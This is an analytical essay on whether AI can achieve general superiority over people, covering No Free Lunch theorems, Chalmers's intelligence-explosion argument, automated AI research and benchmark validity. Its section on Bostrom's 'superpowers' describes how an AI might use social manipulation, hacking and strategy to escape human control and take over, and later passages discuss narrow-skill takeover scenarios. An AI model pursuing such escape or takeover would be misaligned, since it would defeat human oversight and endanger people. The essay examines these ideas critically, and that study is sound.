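where both sums run over every possible function *f*, and P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly the values *y* in its first *m* tries. If an algorithm involves no chance, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) notes. The theorem then means that both algorithms see the sequence *y* on the same number of functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen must therefore have the same average for both. Wolpert and Macready did not count computing time, so one algorithm could still be much faster than another.

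For example, three boxes each either contain a prize (1) or are empty (0), which gives eight possible arrangements. Ann and Bob may each open two boxes. Ann always opens boxes 1 and 2. Bob opens box 3 first, then box 2 if he found a prize or box 1 if he didn't.

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Ann's prizes | Bob's prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
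| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both find eight prizes in total, an average of one per arrangement. Bob gains nothing by responding to what he finds, because he learns nothing about the other boxes from opening the first. Whatever is in box 3, box 1 has a prize in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does box 2. No cleverer plan could do better, for the same reason.

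A related theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose a program sees some items labelled "yes" or "no" and has to guess the labels of other items. Every such program is right 50% of the time on average over all possible ways of labelling the items, no better than tossing a coin (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

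An average over every possible problem includes many that never come up. Suppose that prizes come in clusters, so that the middle box always matches at least one of the boxes beside it. This rules out the arrangements 0-1-0 and 1-0-1. Across the six that are left, Ann finds a total of six prizes and Bob finds seven. Bob's plan now makes sense, because when he finds a prize in box 3 he looks for another beside it in box 2, and when he doesn't, he tries box 1, at the far end. He finds one prize fewer than Ann in 1-1-0, but one more in both 0-0-1 and 0-1-1. The only other arrangement in which he would do worse than Ann is 0-1-0, which clustering rules out, so he finishes one prize ahead.

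In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms do equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is *closed under permutation*. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* defines this as meaning that shuffling a problem's values among the options always gives another problem in the set. The clustered boxes fail this test, because shuffling 0-0-1 can produce 0-1-0, which is not in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets that can be made from the eight arrangements, only 15 pass. For larger problems the share becomes negligible, and Igel and Toussaint say that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to pass.

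Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real problems share a structure that one learner could use. They measured structure by how far a computer can compress the data, since random data hardly compress at all. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by at least 20 bits is below one in 500,000. They trained neural networks on real data sets and used the networks to compress the labels, which came out far shorter than random labels would have.

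Goldblum and colleagues then took a type of network designed for images and gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with the numbers rearranged as if they were pixels. The tables lacked the spatial patterns of pictures, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions. They concluded that these networks are biased towards simple patterns of any kind, and that real data from very different domains tend to contain such patterns. They also found this bias in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and even in untrained language models.

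This is good evidence that one learning method can work in many domains. It does not show that one trained network can perform well in all of them at once, because each network in the experiment with tables was trained on only one data set.

David Wolpert warns against dismissing the theorem too quickly in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He writes that he never meant to claim that all problems are equally likely, and that the assumption is a tool for proving other results. But he adds that showing that real-world problems aren't equally likely isn't enough to justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well when its assumptions match the problems it gets. If the prizes in the box game tended to be spread out, the arrangements would still be far from equally likely, but Bob's plan would work badly.

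Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who have the same set of learning methods. Both test each method on data it hasn't seen, but the first keeps the method that does best and the second keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Scientists prefer the first approach, so they must be assuming something about the world, although nobody has managed to state exactly what.

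Specialists need that assumption too, because a program that predicts protein shapes is useless if the next protein follows different rules from the last thousand. Averaged over all possible problems, neither a person nor a lizard does better than guessing, so the theorem gives no reason to expect specialists to beat generalists. In the actual world, as the reader who replied to Hoel pointed out, people beat lizards at a huge variety of tasks.

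Hoel partly anticipated this in his essay for The Intrinsic Perspective. He acknowledged that the theorem does not account for how likely each problem is, and said he was relying on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" in evolution, engineering and thought. His case therefore depends on examples of real trade-offs, and on whether they would apply to machines.

### Trade-offs that come from biology

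Many of the limits on human intelligence have causes that a computer doesn't share. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* lists several in its reply to Kelly and Hoel. A larger brain would need more energy and produce more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. Packing smaller neurons more densely would speed up communication between them, but our neurons are already near the size at which they begin to fire at random. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so distant parts of a very large brain would take too long to communicate.

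Natural selection also rewarded abilities that have little to do with solving problems. The essay points out that a likeable person can benefit from other people's intelligence without having much of their own. A machine would not need to spend resources on finding a mate or fighting off infections, so its designers could leave out those abilities without weakening the ones they want.

Machines also face physical constraints, since chips use electricity, produce heat and take time to exchange data. But a data centre can draw far more power than a brain, and its size isn't limited by the need to fit through a birth canal. According to the essay, machines will eventually face trade-offs, but nobody knows where. We therefore can't infer from brains whether those limits lie above or below human ability.

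The essay's other argument is that people's abilities tend to correlate positively, whereas Hoel described them as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others. This is a fair objection to Hoel's picture, but it doesn't rule out trade-offs. Richer households tend to have both larger homes and better cars, even though every household that spends more on its home has less left for a car. Similarly, people's overall resources for thinking could differ enough to make their abilities correlate, even if each brain has to divide the resources it has. The correlations show only that such trade-offs don't dominate the differences between people.

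Hoel's best evidence that exceptional skill requires a sacrifice was savants. The essay offers two replies. Some savants function well in general, which would be hard to explain if the sacrifice were always necessary. The brain changes that produce savant skills might also cause damage for unrelated reasons.

### Using specialists as tools

A generalist doesn't have to match a specialist if it can use one. An accountant with a calculator does sums as well as the calculator and can also decide which sums to do. People as a group already come close to Hoel's superorganism in this way. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive heat and cold that we can't, but with the right equipment we can live almost anywhere on Earth. The essay on free lunches argues that we could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if we wanted to, while they could not do the same to us.

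An AI system can use tools in the same way, for example by sending a chess position to a chess program and reading the answer. If no suitable tool exists, it may be able to write one. The essay argues that this defeats Hoel's prediction that specialists will replace generalists, because a generalist would have no reason to compete with specialists if it could use their results better than people can.

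Combining a general system with specialised tools has drawbacks too. The system has to recognise when it needs help, describe the problem in a form the tool accepts, and notice when the answer is wrong. It may also fail to use a tool it has. Claude Code had a chess library loaded when it struggled with the chess endgame. Some tools are also very hard to build. A general system without access to AlphaFold could not quickly write an equivalent, because AlphaFold depended on a specialised design and on data that biologists had spent decades collecting.

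Goldfeder and colleagues accept combinations of this kind but see them as a success for specialisation. They recommend building the strongest specialists possible and, where necessary, joining them in systems that engineers have designed to coordinate them. They make a similar point about *mixture-of-experts* models, which look general from outside but get their best results by specialising internally. These models send each piece of input to only a few parts of a large network.

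That describes the inside of the system correctly, but it doesn't support Kelly's argument. A person who asks a question gets the same answer whether the system used one set of parameters, several expert parts or a separate program. The whole system could be generally superior even if none of its parts is. The claim must then be about the whole system, because the language model might do much worse without its tools.

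### The costs that remain

Goldfeder and colleagues' most practical argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. This works well against a machine that is supposed to master everything computable. But they treat tasks as having nothing in common, which makes the argument weaker against a machine that has to master a long but finite list.

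Suppose there are ten tasks, and each takes 10 hours to learn. If the tasks are unrelated, a generalist needs 100 hours, as many as ten specialists put together. Now suppose that 8 of the 10 hours go on basics that all the tasks share, such as reading. The generalist needs 8 hours for the basics and 2 for each task, or 28 in total, while ten specialists who learn separately still need 100. For someone who wants only one task done, a specialist is still quicker to train, at 10 hours instead of 28. The training time a generalist needs therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and the experiments on language models suggest that they overlap only partly.

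Learning one task can also damage performance on another, which researchers call *negative transfer* or interference. Suppose a program has one adjustable number and has to use it for two tasks. One task goes best when the number is 2 and the other when it is 6. If the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best value, the best compromise is 4, with an error of 4 on both tasks. Two separate programs would have no error. One program could do equally well if it had two numbers and a way to identify the task, but it would be larger. Mixture-of-experts models use this solution on a much greater scale. Developers can therefore often reduce interference by building a larger system.

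Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a machine that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it contains something like a specialist. Their evidence is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. AlphaFold shows that specialising can work extremely well, but showing that it works better would require a comparison with a general system given the same budget and data, and they report none.

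Existing comparisons give mixed results. Hoel cited work by Julian Togelius, who studies game-playing AI, in which none of a set of fairly simple programs did well across a range of computer games. General methods have since done much better. Goldblum and colleagues write that engineers used to build separate kinds of systems for language, images and other data, but one type of network, the transformer, has replaced many of them.

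Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that GPT-4, a general model, could beat systems that Google had specially trained for medical questions. They gave it no extra medical training and changed only how they asked the questions. In programming, OpenAI compared general models with o1-ioi, which used strategies its engineers had designed by hand for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The specialised system placed in the 49th percentile in the live contest. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without those strategies.

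Neither result shows that generality comes without trade-offs. GPT-4 and o3 were very expensive to train, and o3 was newer than the model behind o1-ioi. Specialists with the same resources might have beaten both. The results do show that a specialist's advantage can be smaller than the improvement from one generation of general models to the next. Hoel has partly changed his mind for similar reasons. In a later note to his essay, he wrote that single systems can now do very well at multiple tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

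Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those that rely on experts' knowledge of a domain. But they distinguish relying on that knowledge from specializing in the domain. They think engineers may one day need to know very little about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they expect the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

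Even when a general system is as good as a specialised one, the specialised system is often cheaper to run. A calculator adds two numbers with a few tiny circuits, while a language model may use billions of parameters to produce the same answer. A bank that makes millions of identical calculations has no reason to pay for abilities that the calculations don't require. Specialised systems will probably remain common for this reason, but that would not show that general superiority is impossible.

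## Domains whose mastery could lead to mastery of others

A specialised system could lead to general superiority if its speciality were building other systems. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this skill. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine.

Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought people would never need to invent anything else after it, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

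Good's argument uses only the machine's skill at design. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a team that accepts this argument and so pushes to make its system extraordinary at programming AI, although the system is still far behind people in social skills and many other areas. Whether a plan like this could work depends on how design skill relates to other abilities.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

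The philosopher David Chalmers set out the conditions precisely. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with a version that assumes a single measure of intelligence, then shows how to do without one. He replaces intelligence with two capacities. G is a capacity that helps a system create other systems with the same capacity, such as programming ability. H is any other capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science. The argument has two premises:

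1. **G amplifies itself.** We can create a system with more G than we have. After that, whenever one system in the line has more G than another, the best system it can create is better by at least the same proportion.
2. **G brings H with it.** For any level of H we choose, a system in the line with enough G will have at least that much H.

If both premises are true and nothing stops these systems from using their abilities, G will rise far above human levels, and so will H.

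For example, suppose people's programming ability is 100 and the best system they can build has an ability of 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as people, so it can build one at least 1.1 times as good as the best people can build, with an ability of at least 121. The next reaches at least 133, and the 49th is more than 100 times as good as people.

This argument compares systems on programming ability, and then separately on whatever else interests us, so it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Kelly could accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still have to answer it. But the argument does require a sensible way to measure each capacity. Chalmers acknowledges that if his original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one.

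Self-amplification alone would only give us better and better programmers. Extending the gains to other abilities depends entirely on the second premise, which allows the link to be very weak. Chalmers considers a case in which the self-amplifying ability, G, has to grow 1,000-fold for another ability, H, to grow 100-fold. If G grows 10% a generation, this takes 73 generations. But if H started at 10 and gained one point each time G doubled, it would only reach 20 in that time.

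Chalmers calls it an open question how closely cognitive capacities correlate. He thinks a measure of intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom, and he warns that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems. Correlations found in today's language models don't settle the question either, because later systems could be very different.

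He offers two reasons for optimism. First, the correlation has to hold only within one type of system, as long as systems of that type can keep creating better ones. Second, the designer does not need H itself, only the ability to create a system that has H. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov at chess, but they built a machine that did.

This second point makes the argument much more plausible, but any general superiority might then belong to a successor rather than the original programmer.

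General superiority also requires improvement in more than one H. If ten domains were important and each had an independent 90% chance of improving enough, the chance that all ten would is about 35%. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities would improve to make the explosion "an interesting one", which is a weaker claim than saying that practically all of them would.

### Chess compared with AI research

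Chess ability can amplify itself, since each version of AlphaZero helped to train a stronger one. This didn't make AlphaZero better at anything else, because the games it played against itself contained only chess positions, moves and results. The improvement also has to stop once play is perfect.

AI research produces training methods, network designs and programs that can be useful in many domains. Suppose a system discovers a way to learn equally well from half as many examples, and its makers use this method to train a successor. If the method works on most kinds of data, the successor will be better than the first system at law, chemistry and conversation, even if the first system knew nothing about them. It will also be better at AI research, so it will be more likely to make the next discovery. The transformer is an example of an invention with such broad effects, as it replaced many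 specialised designs.

This process could fail in several ways. The discovery might help with only one kind of problem, as parts of AlphaFold's specialised design did. The successor might improve at everything except research, or need more computing power than anyone can supply.

AI research may not be a single domain. It includes reading papers, writing programs, choosing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. A system that did all of this better than the best researchers would probably have to be good at quite a few other things already, so its success would be evidence of wide ability as well as a way to gain more. A system that was superhuman only at making programs run faster would be much narrower, and could get stuck when the next improvement required a new idea.

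Skill at intelligence tests, like skill at chess, may not help a machine master other domains. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about Bostrom's book of the same name, discusses an imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455. It quotes Bostrom's warning that special-purpose algorithms might let a machine answer standard test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

### Bostrom's superpowers

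Bostrom used the term *superpowers* for six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table follows *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter.

| Superpower | How an AI might use it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | To make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | To achieve distant goals and overcome opposition |
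| Social manipulation | To escape human control and win support |
| Hacking | To steal computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | To create military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | To make money for its other plans |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was merely more persuasive than any single person would not have the superpower of social manipulation.

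Intelligence amplification leads most directly to mastery of the other domains. For example, an AI without social skills might use its research ability to build them. But there may be other routes. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with extreme powers of persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it. An AI that was extremely good at making money could presumably hire them.

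Designing AI may not be the only skill that could lead to mastery of other domains. An AI that was superhuman at persuasion or making money could use that skill to get people to do other kinds of work, including AI research. At least at first, this research would take the AI no further than the researchers could go. Chess is also in demand, but a chess program couldn't win enough prize money to fund an AI laboratory.

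*Superintelligence 8* also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them, and Davis asked whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse.

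Davis's objection is a good reason not to infer power from a general increase in intelligence, but it is weaker against an argument about particular skills. People may owe their position largely to a few abilities, such as language and passing on knowledge. If so, it matters a great deal which abilities a machine improves.

### How much AI research AI systems do

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model, Claude. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

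By August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, where a system finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

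This is evidence that AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building AI, but it is weaker evidence of the self-amplification that Chalmers described. An AI system can lead a task without doing it better than the best researchers, and a person still supervises. The index also measures who does the work, while Chalmers's premise is about how much better the resulting systems become.

Suppose that 26% of a laboratory's work used to take 26% of its time and now takes none, while the rest goes at the old speed. The laboratory would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, it would have to eliminate half the original time. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the tasks it shares with people. It could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work, or if many of the tasks Claude leads would not otherwise have been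 done.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were just below the standard for AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and other laboratories may not record or classify their work the same way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI work. It also says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently help create better and better successors, has not arrived.

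Claude's progress in AI research doesn't test Tegmark's imaginary plan, which relies on a system with research skill and little else, because Claude can already converse, translate and answer legal questions. A better test for a feedback loop would give older and newer models the same research problem, computing power and human help, and compare the systems they produce. For the loop to work, the newer models would have to produce systems that are better at research, as well as better programs.

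### Experiments take time

Kelly's fifth objection to superhuman AI was that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. On his blog, The Technium, he argued that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it. Researchers need experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to produce results. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

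Simulations can help narrow down the possibilities, but Kelly pointed out that they are faster than reality only because they leave things out. Someone then has to check whether what they left out was important. Kelly thought that inventing better minds would likewise take data and trial and error as well as thought.

This is a strong argument against instant progress, which some predictions of an intelligence explosion seem to assume, but a weaker one against a gradual feedback loop. Many AI experiments run entirely on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Large experiments still need expensive chips and weeks or months of training, but a better researcher could choose more useful experiments, learn more from each one, or find small tests that predict the results of large ones. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly, and his list of possible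 minds included one that could create a greater mind, which could create a greater one still.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes that getting and processing raw materials could be the main limit on a young AI trying to improve itself. It also agrees with Kelly that there is little evidence for exponential growth, but argues that growth wouldn't have to be exponential to be dangerous, because even steady or irregular improvement could eventually become too fast for people to follow.

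The need for experiments would slow progress in some abilities much more than others. An AI that does AI research could test a new system's mathematical ability on thousands of problems overnight, but it might need years to find out whether patients treated by a new medical AI lived longer. The abilities of the systems it builds could therefore remain very uneven, and they would not be superior in general until they had also improved in the domains that are slow to test.

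### Diminishing returns

Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, so the industry needed far more money and labour to keep up the pace.

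Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever is working on them. Bottlenecks could also slow these researchers down. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a process that take nine-tenths of its time, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast.

Research probably gets harder as it progresses, but in a feedback loop the researchers also improve. Suppose each step takes 20% more work than the one before. If every step makes AI researchers 30% more productive, the next step takes about 8% less time than the last. If it makes them only 10% more productive, the next step takes about 9% more time. With diminishing returns, progress can therefore either speed up or slow down, depending on which effect is larger. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for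 research becoming harder.

Chalmers also considered the possibility that the improvements shrink, with a 10% improvement leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but they would compound to only about 21%. He thought this was the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. His main reply was that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

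Thorstad's criticism of this example is convincing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his success is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. The self-amplification premise also requires that the machines be able to design things, and Turing's had no obvious ability to do so.

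Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess result depends partly on the rating scale. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, which illustrates Chalmers's warning about scales. Over the course of these steady gains, computers also went from losing to the world champion to playing far better than him.

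Thorstad argues against the prediction that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. General superiority requires much less, because even a small lead counts. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. If AI systems are already close to human ability in most domains, a short burst of improvement could be enough to surpass it. His argument is therefore much better evidence against an intelligence explosion than against general superiority.

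### Improving only what researchers can measure

An automated AI researcher has to know whether a change has made a system better. In mathematics and programming, it can check answers or run tests, then keep the changes that raise the score. Advice and jokes are much harder to score. The researcher might therefore produce systems that are far better at mathematics but no better at judging when to leave a grieving person alone. Chalmers's second premise would then be false, because research skill would keep growing without improving those other abilities.

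Bad measurements could even make a system worse. If the researcher scored conversation by how long people kept talking, it might produce a system that people found hard to stop talking to. The system's scores would rise while its skill at conversation declined.

One reply is that developers can ask people to judge answers that no program can check, although this is slow and people can be wrong. Another is that finding better measures is part of AI research, so a superhuman researcher might be better at that too. Training on things that are easy to check also sometimes improves other abilities, though the mixed results of mathematics training in language models suggest that this is unreliable.

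None of these replies shows that every important ability would improve. The objection seems strongest for abilities where people disagree about what a good result is, or where results take decades to appear. There may be fewer of these abilities than it seems, but general superiority would require progress in most of them.

Even if every ability could improve, somebody would still have to improve it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build more capable systems, or governments might stop them. The systems themselves might conclude that creating successors was not in their interests.

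### Harm without general superiority

A machine could do enormous damage without being better than people at everything, just as someone can break into a bank's computers without being better than the bank's staff at anything else. So Kelly's prediction that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do is not very reassuring, even if he is right.

Bostrom thought that some sets of skills would be enough for an agent to take over much of the reachable universe, even if they were strong in only a few narrow areas. He assumed that the agent was patient, careful about risks to its own existence, and free of opponents. An AI today would face billions of people who could switch off its computers. His conclusion is therefore about how few skills might be enough for an agent already in charge, not how many it would need to take charge.

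In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a more ordinary case, an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired a very large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign for them. Both outcomes are plausible. One extreme ability can cause serious disruption, but an AI with no other abilities might be unable to defend what it had gained.

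A person can often make up for what a narrow system lacks. A system that could only find weaknesses in software would have no plans of its own, but a criminal could supply the plan, choose the target and provide the money. Together they would have more abilities than either has alone. To judge how dangerous a system is, we therefore need to consider who might use it and what tools they have, as well as what it can do by itself.

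Keeping a system narrow can still make it safer. Chalmers discussed building AI that would answer questions or carry out particular tasks but have no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first step but was unlikely to last, because people would eventually build AI with abilities like ours. Until then, how much a narrow system protected people would depend on which abilities its developers left out. Removing knowledge of poetry from a hacking system, for example, would not make anyone safer.

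## How to read a claim that an AI system is superhuman

Most of what the public hears about an AI system's abilities starts as a test score. For example, a model answers nearly every problem on a mathematics test, somebody calls it superhuman at mathematics, and somebody else concludes that machines are now smarter than people. Each of these claims is broader than the one before and needs more evidence.

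| Step | What somebody infers | Evidence the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| From a score to an ability | It answered these problems, so it can solve problems of this kind | Similar results on new and reworded questions, and on other tests of the same ability |
| From an ability to a domain | It can solve problems of this kind, so it is better at mathematics than the best mathematicians | A fair sample of what mathematicians do, results from the best people on the same tasks, and a search for weak spots |
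| From a domain to general superiority | It is better at mathematics, so it is better at practically everything | Results from many other domains |

An argument can be weak even when each of its steps is fairly safe. If an argument has three steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

A system can also be called "superhuman" for meeting a low standard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, language models achieve "superhuman" results on many benchmarks by beating average human accuracy. An average adult would get most graduate physics questions wrong, so a model's higher score is little evidence of how it compares with physicists.

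### What a test measures in a machine

A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect what its designers want to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, and psychologists apply it to things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Kearns applies it to language models. People who want software to file their taxes care about its score on a mathematics benchmark only as evidence that it can do mathematics.

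A high score can have causes other than skill. For example, the model may have seen the questions during training. Researchers have also found that rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can change scores drastically. That shouldn't happen if the scores reflected only skill at the task.

Testing a model on new questions and on a second benchmark makes a claim of superhuman ability easier to judge. OpenAI tested its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. Because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, OpenAI also built a new version of the benchmark, dated June to August 2026. On ExploitGym, another test of the same skill, Astra succeeded only 42.4% of the time. The perfect score alone could have suggested that Astra had mastered the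 skill.

Exams written for people have a further problem that new questions can't fix. An exam tests only part of what a profession requires, and examiners assume that anyone who passes has the other abilities. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember a client's name the next day, so no examiner checks. An AI system that passes may lack the abilities that nobody tested. In *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

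An IQ score compares a person with a population. The tester counts the correct answers, finds what share of people got fewer, and converts the result to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more. A machine that got as many answers right as those people would also score 145 or more, but this would show only where it ranks among people on those puzzles. Psychologists treat the score as a sign of wider ability because it helps predict school results and job performance, but that evidence comes entirely from people.

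One useful check is whether a machine misses the same questions as people. Suppose that people who get 30 of 40 questions right mostly miss the ten hardest. If a machine also gets 30 right but misses many of the easiest, its score probably reflects a different set of abilities.

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they demand, compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was said to measure with those it actually measured. The overlap was 40% for the best benchmark and zero for nine of the others, including the SAT and LSAT (American entrance tests for university and law school) and a civil service exam. These exams may still be useful for choosing among people. An exam can predict how students will do even if its questions mix several abilities, because students who are strong in one of those abilities tend to be strong in the others.

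The team's own method rates each question on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. It then estimates how demanding a question each model can handle and uses this to predict success on new questions. Given one question that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got right and one it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first about 85% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The questions came from kinds of task not used to develop the method, which is good evidence that its estimates reflect more than performance on the original tests.

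### One brilliant result or one absurd mistake

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule against judging a whole system by one result applies equally to enthusiasts who cite an excellent IQ score and sceptics who cite a bizarre failure.

To support the part about failures, they cite research on programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely different label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had not learned what the objects were, but the programs recognised objects differently from people, in a way that usually worked and failed in different cases.

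The rule guards well against hasty conclusions, but it is too strict if it means that one result should never change our expectations. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across language models, so one very good score is some evidence about a model's other scores. Some kinds of failure can also be informative.

The most obvious consideration is how often a system fails. A system that gives one absurd answer in 10,000 may be more reliable than a person, while one that fails every time has a real gap in its abilities. The number of other tasks the failure affects also matters. Mislabelling a doctored photograph of a strawberry would hardly affect a legal assistant's work, but forgetting every instruction overnight would affect almost all of it.

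How a tester found a failure also affects what it shows about the system. The programs that beat KataGo had trained specifically to find its weaknesses. Their wins proved that KataGo had a serious weakness, but not that it often came up in ordinary games. Failures in a random sample of tasks are better evidence of how often a system fails.

Random sampling also gives a rough idea of how many failures should count against a claim of general superiority. Suppose researchers agree on a long list of domains that matter to people, pick 50 at random, and find that a system beats people in all 50. They can then be 95% confident that it loses in fewer than about 6% of the domains on the list. To get that figure below 1%, they would need to test about 300 randomly chosen domains without finding a loss. If the system lost in 10 of the original 50, it would be very hard to argue that it was superior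 in practically all domains.

The rule therefore treats a single success and a single failure alike, but ten losses in a fair sample of 50 could refute a claim of general superiority, while ten wins would do little to establish it. The losses would matter much less to a claim of general intelligence as Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand it, because that requires only the ability to achieve a broad range of goals, and people also fail at many things.

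### Levels and profiles

Morris and colleagues' grid rates depth and breadth of ability separately, so that readers don't mistake one outstanding result for broad ability. Below the superhuman level, a system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. To earn one of these ratings as a general system, it has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could therefore be superhuman at mathematics but only competent overall.

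This is a sensible way to state a claim, but the grid has no agreed set of tests, so two people could put the same system in different boxes. Burnell and colleagues, who built on the grid, write that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides thinking into ten domains, following a widely used theory of human abilities, and scores a system out of 10 in each. Full marks in every domain would mean that the system matched a well-educated adult.

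| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

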